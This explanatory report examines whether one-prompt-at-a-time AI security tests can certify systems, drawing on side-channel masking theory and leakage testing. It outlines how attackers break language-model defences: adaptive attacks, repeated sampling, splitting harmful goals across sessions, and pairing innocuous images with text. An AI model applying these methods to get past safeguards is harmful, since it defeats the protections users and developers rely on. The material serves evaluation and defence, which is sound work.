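# Can tests of one metric or one prompt at a time certify AI systems against attackers who combine signals?

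## What it means to certify an AI system, and against whom

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it to learn how well it would withstand real attackers. Developers test their own models, outside evaluators test them for customers and governments, and the results go into safety reports. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence. Someone who certifies a system goes further and states, based on the tests, that it is secure enough for other people to rely on.

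Many of the tests probe one thing at a time. A tester sends one prompt and scores the reply, or records one signal the system gives off, then moves to the next item. Attackers can instead hold a long conversation, try the same thing five hundred times, or combine two weaknesses that are each too small to matter alone. How much does passing these tests prove about a system that such people will attack?

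A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 image-text pairs. People rated each image, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, and seventeen vision-language models (which take both images and text) were then asked to do the same. Where image, text and pair were all unsafe, the models were right about 90% of the time. Where only the pair was unsafe and both parts were safe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three labels. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly on their own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

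The size of this effect is uncertain. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* that most of the single images and texts in VLSU are labelled "borderline", which leaves fewer clean cases than the total suggests. In their own set of 1,630 captioned images, the harmful examples combine a harmless picture with a harmless caption. Six open models, asked directly, scored between 45.9 and 67.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. The gap therefore depends a good deal on the model, but because there can be a gap, a certifier can't assume that a system that passes separate tests on each channel will also pass when the channels are combined.

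### The basic terms

NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, defines an evaluation in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model. A metric is a number computed from the results, such as the share of harmful replies, and a benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many people can run. A channel is one route by which an attacker can learn from a system or influence it, such as the timing of network packets, a user's prompt, or a web page that the system retrieves. A single-turn test consists of one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn test is a conversation in which the tester's later prompts can respond to earlier replies.

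The most common metric in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this number has no clear meaning until the tester has fixed a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and under what conditions the attacker works. A judge, often another language model, also has to decide whether each reply was harmful, and it makes mistakes. The rate also depends on what the testers count. One team may report the share of attempts that succeeded, and another the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once in many attempts. The second figure can be far larger for the same system.

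An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes adaptive from non-adaptive attacks on programs that browse the web on a user's behalf. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack. Its adaptive attacker can query the defended program for up to ten rounds, see how it responds, and revise the page each time. Those rounds are part of the attack budget, which is the attempts, time, money, access and skill that a test allows the attacker. A taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A claim that a system is secure is incomplete unless it describes the attacker.

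### Averages and attackers

Most measurement in machine learning is about averages. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly is considered better than one that answers 95%, and it usually matters little which questions each gets wrong. In security it matters a lot, because an attacker can choose the questions the model gets wrong.

Kaur's arithmetic shows the difference between the average-case question and the security question. Suppose a tester sends 520 harmful prompts, gets one harmful reply, and wants to know whether the true rate of harmful replies is 1% or 0.5%. One harmful reply favours the lower rate, since a 1% rate would have produced about five. That reasoning is sound for the average-case question. For the security question, however, the tester has found a working attack, and an attacker who finds the same prompt can use it again.

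Security researchers judge a defence by the strongest attacker it may have to face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90%. The original figures may still have been correct, because they came from tests against fixed lists of attack prompts or weak automated attackers.

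"One working attack is enough" holds when a single success does serious damage, or when an attacker who has succeeded once can easily repeat the attack or pass it on. The worst case then matters more than the average. If each success does only a little harm (a rude reply, say), the average is roughly the right thing to measure, and a defence that cuts it by nine-tenths is worth having.

### Three strengths of claim

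The weakest claim a tester can make is "we found no failure". To back it, the tester needs a record of what was tried and enough trials that a flaw would probably have shown up. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a flaw of a given size if one exists. Kaur calculates that if the true harm rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, which is a power of 95%. The same formula gives about 3,000 prompts for a rate of one in a thousand and about 300,000 for one in a hundred thousand. Kaur sets two conditions besides sample size. The test inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use, and good performance must carry over to inputs outside the test set.

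Attackers make the condition about resemblance very hard to meet, because they look for inputs that the testers left out. Even an attacker who doesn't do this may succeed. A clean run of 299 prompts is compatible with a harm rate just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who draws 299 fresh prompts of the same kind has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

A stronger, effort-bounded claim is that the system resists attackers up to a stated attack budget. Evidence for it has to come from capable people or programs that used the full budget, adapted to the defence and still failed. There must also be some reason to think they would have succeeded against a weak system. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a team of attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor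 of nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to shift the odds as much towards a harm rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. If the team would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Testers can check for this with a positive control, a flaw planted to see whether the attackers find it.

Nasr and colleagues argue against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, and say that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That seems right, but a claim that a system resists an amateur attacker for one hour can still be true and useful if it states both limits. Similarly, surviving ten rounds of queries supports only a claim about attacks of that length.

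The strongest claim is a class-wide guarantee, a proof that no attack in a precisely defined class can succeed. It requires exact definitions of the class and of success, and evidence that the system as built matches the system in the proof. Cryptographers take this approach when they define security against every attacker with bounded computing power. Researchers on image classifiers studied a narrower problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and they could devise certified defences for such bounded problems.

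Language models have no obvious equivalent to a limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. Researchers usually let the attacker type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. The paper describes even the pixel problem as largely unsolved after a decade. A class of attacks can also be defined exactly but be too small. For example, a proof about changes to pixels does not cover an attacker who also rewrites the caption.

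### Five ways to combine

"Combining signals" covers several quite different activities, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The most familiar way to combine signals is to pool weak clues. An eavesdropper cannot read an encrypted conversation with a chatbot, but packet sizes and packet timing are each slight clues to its topic. With one clue, the eavesdropper can guess the topic little better than chance, but combining many clues may make the guess much more accurate.

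Some attacks combine pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose you split the code of a safe into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and give one number to each of two people. Neither person learns anything about the code from their own number, but together they can open the safe. The order of an attack is the number of separate observations or inputs that must be combined for it to work, so this is a second-order attack. Requests to AI systems can have a looser version of this structure, in which every part looks innocent. Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) observe in *FragBench* that existing benchmarks evaluate prompts singly or within one chat, so they miss a malicious goal that an attacker has spread over separate sessions.

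Adapting over turns means choosing each move based on the last reply. For example, a caller who wants a stranger's address asks a receptionist for it directly. When that fails, the caller asks a related question and uses the answer to decide what to ask next.

An attacker needs no ingenuity to repeat a prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail ninety-nine times and work the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calculates that if tries are independent, a 1% chance of success per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The chapter also cites an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent undisguised harmful prompts, drew 50 replies to each with the randomness turned up, and counted an attack as successful if any reply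 was harmful. The success rate was 83%.

Finally, an attacker can combine techniques or input channels in a single attempt, for instance by putting part of a request in a picture and part in writing. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models in several languages, found that attacks using images that mix pictures with written text succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks using pictures alone.

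A test can catch one kind of attack and miss another. Repeating each prompt five hundred times will almost certainly expose a system that gives way one time in a hundred, but not one that gives way only to a well-chosen follow-up question. A skilled tester who holds one long conversation per topic can find the second weakness but is likely to miss the first. Neither method would detect a goal divided among ten separate accounts. A monitor that links the accounts might detect it, but would not stop an attack that stacks several techniques in one message.

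A test that feeds the system two channels is not necessarily a joint test. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, audited five public benchmarks in which safety is supposed to depend on both the picture and the request. In all five, the picture alone strongly predicted the right answer, and in one, simple colour statistics perfectly separated safe items from unsafe ones. When the researchers removed this shortcut by pairing a harmless and a harmful request with the same photograph, the wording of the requests became a shortcut instead. A classifier that saw a grey rectangle in place of the photograph still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 96% of the time.

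For example, their remedy would pair pictures of a fresh dish and a spoiled one with two requests, one to describe the dish and one to explain how to serve it. Of the four combinations, only asking how to serve the spoiled dish is harmful, so a rule that uses only the picture or only the wording can pick out the harmful case in at most half of such groups.

### Why simple tests are still worth running

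One-at-a-time tests are still useful. They are cheap, and a tester can run thousands of them overnight. Repeating the same items with the same settings and the same judge lets people compare two models, or one model before and after a change. NAAIMES recommends automated evaluations for their scale and consistency, particularly as a baseline or for screening, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds that they help organisations short of time, expertise or money. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that once testers know how hard each item is, they can reuse it on new models and choose a broad or a deep selection as needed.

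People who favor elaborate attacks sometimes underrate breadth. The Stanford chapter compares two ways to spend fifty hours of testing. Fifty testers could each spend an hour across many kinds of attack, or five experts could each spend ten hours on a single kind. The experts will find harder attacks, the fifty testers will find neglected areas, and neither plan is better for every purpose.

A clean result is also evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, shifts the odds by more than a factor of ten in favor of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate.

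A failed test can prove that a system produces harmful replies, though no number of passed tests can prove that it never will. If one plain prompt reliably gets a harmful reply, no combined attack is needed to show that the system can produce it. The tester must still check that the reply was harmful. The Stanford chapter mentions a prompt set that classed a request for tips on adult dating apps as harmful, and a model that answers that request has not failed.

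The two bodies that recommend these tests limit their claims about them. NIST writes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and NAAIMES excludes adversarial testing of safeguards from the scope of its guide.

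## What theory says about combining signals

A secret bit S is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A device tosses a fair coin to get a second bit X, then computes Y = S XOR X, which is 0 when S and X are equal and 1 when they differ. One eavesdropper sees only X and another sees only Y. The four combinations of S and X are equally likely.

| S | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
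| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first eavesdropper sees only X, a coin toss unrelated to S, and so learns nothing about S. The second sees only Y and also learns nothing about S. If Y is 1, for example, the device is in the second or third row, and S is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. In information theory terms, X and Y each carry zero bits of information about S. But if the eavesdroppers share their results, they can compute X XOR Y, which equals S, so X and Y together carry the full one bit of information about S.

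A tester who studied only X would correctly conclude that it reveals nothing about S, and the same is true of Y. The device therefore correctly passes both tests, even though anyone who sees both signals can recover the whole secret. More data or more precise measurements of each signal separately would not expose the leak, because it exists only in the pair.

The trick works with any number of pieces. Toss d − 1 coins, XOR all the results with S, and use the answer as the last piece. Any d − 1 of the d pieces, or shares, then look like fair coin tosses, and all d together give S. So a tester who has checked every signal and every pair of signals can still miss a leak that takes three. Unless something about the design rules out larger combinations, passing at one size proves nothing about the next. (An attacker can build the same structure into an AI model, as a trigger whose parts look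 harmless.)

### Noise and the number of shares

Smartcard engineers use this trick on purpose and call it masking. The device splits each secret value into random shares and computes on the shares, so an attacker who measures its power consumption has to recover several values instead of one.

*Towards Efficient Second-Order Power Analysis* (Waddle and Wagner, 2004) works through an attack on a secret bit split into two shares. As an illustration, suppose a chip draws 11 units of power when it handles a share equal to 0 and 9 units when the share is 1, and it handles the two shares at different moments. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the readings at each moment average 10 whatever the secret is. But an attacker can multiply the two readings from the same run. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal and the product is 121 or 81, which averages 101. If the secret is 1, the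 shares differ and the product is always 99. An attacker who averages enough products can tell which secret the chip holds. The basic form of TVLA, a standard leakage test for cryptographic hardware, looks at the average power at each moment separately, so it would pass this chip however many recordings the tester made.

Combining signals makes the attack harder in two ways. Real readings are noisy, and multiplying two of them roughly squares the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker also has to find the right two moments, and a recording with 10,000 time points contains about 50 million pairs. Waddle and Wagner avoid trying every pair by comparing each recording with shifted copies of itself, which takes only a little extra computing but requires more recordings.

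Noise makes masking effective. Suppose each share is written as +1 or −1 and the attacker sees it with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of standard deviation σ. The product of all d shares is the secret, also written as +1 or −1, so the signal in the product of the readings still has size 1. The noise in that product grows to about σᵈ if σ is well above 1. Averaging reveals a signal of size 1 under noise of size s after about s² readings, so the attack needs about σ²ᵈ readings. With σ = 10, the attack needs about 100 readings for an unmasked bit, 10,000 for two shares and a million for three.

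A better attack might need fewer observations than this one, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of shares. Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that there is a lower bound on the observations any attacker needs to tell a secret 0 from a secret 1 with success probability α. *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (Prouff and Rivain, 2013) restates this bound as σ^(d + 4 log α / log σ), which simplifies to α⁴σᵈ. For σ = 10 and a 90% success probability, the minimum is about 66 observations with two shares and about 6,600 with four.

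Chari and colleagues considered shares that leak while the device does nothing with them. A real chip computes on its shares, and each computation leaks again. Prouff and Rivain proved a limit on what an attacker can learn about the input and key of a block cipher, a common type of encryption algorithm, from the leakage of one full run. With d shares, the limit is T/ωᵈ bits, where ω measures the noise and T counts the cipher's operations (each nonlinear multiplication counts twice). If T were 1,000 and ω were 10, two shares would give a weak limit of 10 bits, and six shares would give 0.001 bits. These limits apply to a single run, but an attacker can usually record many.

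The theorem makes strong assumptions. The designer must be able to set the noise level and raise it in proportion to the number of shares. The device must also have a component that replaces the random masks with fresh ones without leaking anything.

The proof also contained a mistake. In *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients* (2024), Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues give a counterexample to one of its lemmas, using two random bits, A and B, and an observer who sees only their product. If the product is 0, the pair is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), so the observer has learned only a little about the pair. But if the observer also knows that B is 1, a product of 0 reveals that A is 0. Under the lemma, the information gained in the second case should be at most twice that in the first, but on the scale used the values are 0.71 and 0.29. The original proof didn't account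 for the way seeing the product changes the odds on B. Béguinot and colleagues found flaws in two later proofs as well. They point out that a flawed proof doesn't make the result false, and they supply a corrected bound in which the leakage from one calculation is still raised to the power of the number of shares.

They also show that adding shares can weaken these guarantees. To multiply two masked values, the chip has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other. It therefore uses each share more often as the number of shares rises, and each use leaks information. Several of the bounds contain a term of the form (nδ)ⁿ, where n is the number of shares and δ is the leakage from one calculation. For δ = 0.1, the term is about 0.026 at four shares, but at ten shares it is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any security. The devices themselves may be more secure than the bounds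 guarantee.

For a long time, it was unclear how much noise masking needs in low-noise settings. *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) proves that masking strictly improves security whenever the leakage δ from each share stays below a threshold, which is 1/2 for bytes combined by XOR. There has to be a threshold because, if every share always reveals its last bit, the attacker can XOR those bits to get the last bit of the secret, however many shares there are. *A Formal Security Proof of Masking* (Ueno, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) identifies the necessary and sufficient condition for masking to become secure as the number of shares grows without limit.

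### Pooling weak signals

When a secret is split using XOR, a single share reveals nothing about it. More often, each signal reveals a little, and what matters is how fast that information adds up as an attacker combines signals.

A common measure is the separation d′ (unrelated to the number of shares). To compute d′, take the distance between the average readings in two cases, such as "the user asked about medicine" and "the user asked about something else", and divide it by the standard deviation of the noise. We can then use d′ to compute the AUC, the probability that a random reading from the first case ranks above a random reading from the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. If the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in both cases, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

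Suppose two channels each have d′ = 1, which gives an AUC of about 0.76, and the attacker adds the two readings. The distance between the averages doubles to 2, but if the noise in the two channels is independent, the standard deviation of the summed noise grows only to √2. The combined separation is therefore 2/√2, or about 1.41, and the AUC rises to about 0.84. In general, combining n equal and independent channels multiplies the separation by √n.

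The gain can be large when there are many channels. A channel with d′ = 0.2 has an AUC of about 0.56, and a tester might reasonably pass any channel below 0.60. With 100 such channels, all independent, the attacker gets d′ = 2 and an AUC of about 0.92. The tester measured each channel accurately but mistakenly treated the pass mark for one channel as a pass mark for the system. Unlike in the XOR case, the tester can fix this without a joint test, as long as the channels are independent, by measuring each d′ precisely and taking the square root of the sum of their squares to get the combined d′.

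If the noise in the two channels has correlation ρ, the combined separation is √(2/(1 + ρ)). At ρ = 1 the second channel is a copy of the first and adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5 the combined AUC is only 0.79. Negative correlation helps the attacker, because the noise cancels when the readings are added. At ρ = −0.5 the separation is 2, the same as four independent channels would give, and the separation grows without limit as ρ approaches −1. So a tester who knows only that each channel's AUC is 0.76 can't tell whether the pair is barely better than one channel or close to perfect.

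### Repeating the attempt

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, because the probability that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The same arithmetic applies to testers and is the source of Kaur's figure of 299 prompts. Zero failures in 300 independent trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

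Together, these two calculations give the number of trials a tester needs. Suppose the attacker gets 100 attempts, and the certifier wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.05%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 trials without a success. At these thresholds, the tester needs roughly 58 such trials for each attempt the attacker will have. That means about 290 trials if the operator locks the attacker out after five tries, but more than 100,000 if the attacker has thousands of accounts.

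An attacker's chance of success over many attempts depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every harmful prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred works every time and the others never do. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. In the second case, the attacker would do better to change the prompt each time. A test report that gives only the average doesn't distinguish the two cases, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than either figure.

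### Defences that fail together

Developers often put several filters in a row, for example one on what the user writes and one on what the model replies. Suppose a tester finds that each stops 99% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second filter stops 99% of the attacks that get past the first, so about 1 in 10,000 attacks gets past both. If the two filters miss exactly the same attacks, 1 in 100 gets past both.

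A tester can't tell these cases apart from the separate results, which are compatible with the pair letting through anything from 0% of attacks (each filter stops everything the other misses) to 1%. The tester needs the second filter's success rate on the attacks that the first one missed. If it stops only half of those, the pair lets through 0.5%, fifty times the rate expected if the filters were independent.

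Overlap seems likely when two filters come from similar training data or the same underlying model, because an unusual phrasing that confuses one may well confuse the other. By the rule of thumb above, a tester who wants to confirm a joint rate below 0.01% needs about 30,000 attacks with no success. It is easier to collect the few hundred attacks that beat the first filter and run those against the second, which can at least rule out near-total overlap. Testers learn little from either method about an attacker who deliberately searches for inputs that both filters miss. That attacker's success depends on whether such inputs exist and how hard they are to find.

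### Proofs against any set of probes

Nobody can test every combination of signals, but for some systems a proof can cover them all. The best-known example is in *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003). *Private Circuits* considers an attacker who places probes on a chip's wires and reads the bits that pass through. The attacker may probe any t wires during a run, then use the results to choose a different set of t wires for the next run. The circuit is private if the attacker could have produced all the probe readings using only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs.

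Their construction replaces each bit with 2t + 1 shares. A NOT gate only needs to flip one share, but AND gates are harder because they combine every share of one input with every share of the other. The circuit hides the intermediate results using a fresh random bit for each pair of shares. A wire inside an AND gate can depend on two shares of the same bit, so the readings from t needles depend on at most 2t shares, and at least one share stays hidden. The circuit grows by a factor of about t². Ishai and colleagues estimate that many cryptosystems use around 1,000 to 10,000 gates, and think the increase is practical.

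This proof is useful because the designer has to guess only how much information will leak, not how. It holds for every set of t wires, including sets no tester would think to try. Tests on single signals can't provide that guarantee for XOR-style leaks.

The security guarantee depends on four assumptions. The first is that the attacker has at most t needles, which is plausible for physical probing because a station with five needles costs far more than a station with one. The others are that the attacker is too slow to move the needles during a run, that the random bits are truly random, and that each wire carries only the value shown in the circuit diagram.

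The last assumption often fails. When a processor overwrites one share with another in a register, its power draw depends on which bits changed, and the XOR of the two shares gives exactly those bits. If the secret is split into two shares, this one observation can reveal it, even though the proof counts it as a single harmless observation. When one observation can show two shares, a proof against t observations may guarantee security against only about half as many.

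The limit of t needles is also a poor description of power analysis. Prouff and Rivain point out that someone who records a chip's power consumption gets a noisy view of the whole computation, not a clean view of t wires. A large number of shares still protects the secret if there is enough noise, but otherwise the number may hardly matter. Bronchain and Standaert (2021), in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, attacked masked encryption software on two common types of small processor. For one cipher, they broke every version they attacked, with three, four, six and eight shares, without looking for a mistake that lowered the number of shares an attacker must combine. Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner (2022), in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, used deep learning to recover messages from software for Kyber,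 an encryption method that NIST had selected as a standard. The software used fifth-order masking, which in theory requires an attacker to combine six observations.

The attackers worked in conditions where the theorem's assumptions did not hold, so their results do not refute it. A certifier who relies on such a proof has to check that its assumptions hold on the physical device.

*From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) describes a masking proof that a computer has checked step by step in the Lean language, which removes the danger of a slip like the one in the 2013 paper. But the proof covers only two shares and an attacker who makes one observation, so the machine-checked part so far covers signals only one at a time. Extending it to more shares needs a new argument. The proof also leaves out the fresh random bits that a real device adds, although *From Finite Enumeration to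 Universal Proof* describes the missing step as a standard one-paragraph argument still to be formalized.

### Certified robustness of classifiers

Machine learning has its own proofs that cover combinations. Changing many pixels, each by an amount too small to see, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A certified defence guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same under every combination of changes up to a stated total size.

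Randomized smoothing is one widely used method. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the guaranteed radius as (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where σ is the size of the added noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winning answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution above. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 84% to 16% gives a radius of about 0.5. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Other methods give exact guarantees by tracing the effect of every possible change through the network, but they need so much time and memory that they are hard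 to use on large models.

The radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the image. Much of the research on attacks instead uses the limit mentioned earlier, 8/255 of the range for each value. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes all of them by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so a certificate for radius 0.5 does not cover it.

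Here too, the total change matters more than its parts. A change of 8/255 to one value has length 0.03, far inside a certificate of radius 0.5. The attacker can make that change to 254 values and stay inside, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 2.3/255. The certificate gives no protection beyond its radius, though an attack may not exist there. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for other pairs of measures, and they warn that a mismatch between the certificate's measure and the attacker's can create unfounded confidence. An attacker can also leave the certified radius by rotating or shifting the image, since a slight rotation can change many values by a large amount.

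They also raise the more basic objection that a certificate guarantees the answer won't change nearby, not that it is right. A classifier that gave every image the same label with a constant score of 0.75 would receive a certificate everywhere and be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then applies to a wrong answer. Attackers who can see the certificates can also use them to work out where to search.

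Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect people who hear "guaranteed" to drop their other precautions. That prediction may be too pessimistic. The mathematics is sound either way, provided that the issuer states the certificate's measure and radius and says that it concerns stability, not accuracy.

### When one-channel tests are enough

Separate tests are enough in some circumstances, and a step in Prouff and Rivain's argument gives an example. Their cipher runs in stages, with fresh masks between one stage and the next, so once the secret is fixed, the randomness in each stage is independent of the randomness in the others. Under that condition, the information about the secret in all the stages together is at most the sum of the information in each, so combining stages that individually carry no information gives an attacker nothing.

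The independence has to hold with the secret fixed. In the XOR example, X and Y are independent of each other, so a test for correlation between them would find none. But for a given S, each one determines the other. Showing that two channels are uncorrelated is therefore not enough to certify them. An engineer usually has to establish this conditional independence from the design, for instance by showing that the two channels draw their randomness from separate sources and never access each other's data.

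Even then, the sum can be large, because a test can only show that a leak is below some limit, not that it is zero. A thousand channels that each leak 0.01 bits could together leak 10 bits. The certifier has to add up the limits and compare the total with the amount the system can safely leak.

Separate tests also suffice when one channel contains everything in the others. For example, an attacker who can see the exact time of every network packet learns nothing more from a log of those times rounded to the nearest second, because the attacker could have done the rounding. The general rule, called the data processing inequality, is that processing a signal, or adding unrelated noise to it, can't increase what it reveals about the secret. A tester can therefore ignore the log, but the test of the exact times has to be thorough and include attacks that combine the timing of many packets.

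For attacks that either succeed or fail, the chance that at least one route works is at most the sum of the routes' individual chances, even if they are correlated. Ten routes that each work with probability at most 0.1% therefore give an attacker at most a 1% chance of success. The bound assumes that using one route doesn't change another's chance of working. A vision-language model processes a picture and its caption together, and one can change the meaning of the other, as the rooftop photograph showed, so this assumption needs evidence for such models.

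A designer can also limit how many observations an attacker can combine. Béguinot and colleagues list key refreshing among the standard hardware countermeasures. The device replaces its secret key after a set number of operations, so an attacker can collect only that many observations of any one key. A one-channel test matches what the attacker can do if the limit is a single observation of a single channel, but if the limit is a thousand observations, the tester has to analyse a thousand together.

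## Leakage tests on cryptographic hardware

The power an encryption chip draws, the radio waves it gives off and the time it takes can all depend on its secret key. A side-channel attack uses these measurements to recover the key without breaking the cipher's mathematics. Typically, the attacker records the chip's power consumption while it encrypts thousands of known messages. The attacker then guesses one byte of the key, works out what the chip would have computed at some step if the guess were right, and checks whether the power draw rises and falls as predicted. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all and then start on the next byte. Sixteen of these searches are enough to find a 128-bit key, even though trying every possible key would be infeasible.

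Paul Kocher published the first side-channel attack in 1996 (Shelton, Wagner et al., *Rosita++*, 2021). Unlike people who test AI systems, laboratories that test chips for side-channel leaks know exactly what the secret is and can measure the noise. Even so, a chip can pass a careful test of one signal at a time and still be easy to break.

### How TVLA works

Evaluators used to try every known attack on a chip, but the list of attacks kept growing. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2011) proposed a test that involves no attacks. The test, which became known as Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), checks whether the chip's power consumption depends on the data it handles. A trace is a recording of the power consumption during one encryption. The main test has five steps.

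1. The tester loads a known key and records many traces while the chip encrypts one fixed message over and over, and many more while it encrypts messages that are effectively random. The tester alternates between the two kinds, so that a slow drift in temperature doesn't look like a leak.
2. The tester splits the traces into two halves, each with both kinds of message, and puts one half aside.
3. At every time point in the first half, the tester computes Welch's t, the difference between the average power for the fixed message and for the random ones, divided by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces.
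4. The tester marks every point where t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. If the averages don't really differ, a given point will cross one of these lines less than once in 100,000 tests.
5. The tester repeats the calculation on the second half. The chip fails if t crosses the same line at the same point in both halves.

Suppose the two averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 5,000 traces in each group, t will be about 5, and the tester will probably mark the point. With 500 in each group, t will be about 1.6, so the same chip with the same leak will almost certainly pass.

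TVLA also includes up to 896 specific tests. Because the tester knows the key, they can calculate any value inside the cipher, sort the random-message traces into two groups by one bit of that value, and compare the groups' averages.

Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on three devices running the AES cipher. An unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of recording, with a largest t of 74.9. It passed all 128 of the specific tests in one category, so a laboratory that ran only those would have approved a card with no defences. An unprotected programmable chip also failed, with a largest t of 190. A masked version of the chip passed after three hours and 216,000 traces, with no t above 3.94. However, it couldn't encrypt the same message repeatedly under the same key, so the researchers couldn't run the fixed-against-random test on it.

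### Testing for combinations

TVLA in this form is a first-order test because it compares averages one point at a time. It can't detect the leak in the masked chip from the last section, which drew 11 units of power for a share equal to 0 and 9 for a share equal to 1.

To find the leak, the tester has to combine points before running the t-test. Schneider and Moradi's *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (2015) shows how to do this efficiently for any number of points. The tester first centres the readings by subtracting the average at each moment, which turns the masked chip's readings into +1 and −1. The tester then multiplies the two centred readings from the same trace. The product is always +1 if the secret is 0 and always −1 if it is 1, so the averages now differ and an ordinary t-test can detect the difference. If the chip handles both shares at the same moment, the tester squares the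 centred reading instead. A third-order test multiplies three centred readings, and so on.

The tester usually doesn't know which points to multiply. Even a short trace of 1,400 time points has 979,300 pairs of different points and about 456 million triples. At the usual threshold, a tester who checked every pair on a chip with no leak would expect about seven false alarms, so the threshold has to rise, and a higher threshold takes more traces to reach. Each multiplication also increases the noise. Shelton and colleagues built a tool that finds and repairs such leaks in masked software, and they stopped at third order. Their third-order analysis took tens of millions of traces, and they expected fourth order to take hundreds of millions, which would take months to record.

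### The 2016 standard

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization made TVLA the only required test for this type of attack on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard, ISO/IEC 17825:2016, asks for 10,000 traces at security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. It requires only first-order tests of one time point at a time. In 2019, Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, calculated what a pass under these rules was worth. (A 2024 edition has since replaced the text they studied.)

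The tests measured leaks by effect size, the same ratio as the separation d′ in the last section. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95%, the number of traces needed is about 52 divided by the square of the effect size. A leak ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many traces to find. The table shows the power of one test at one time point.

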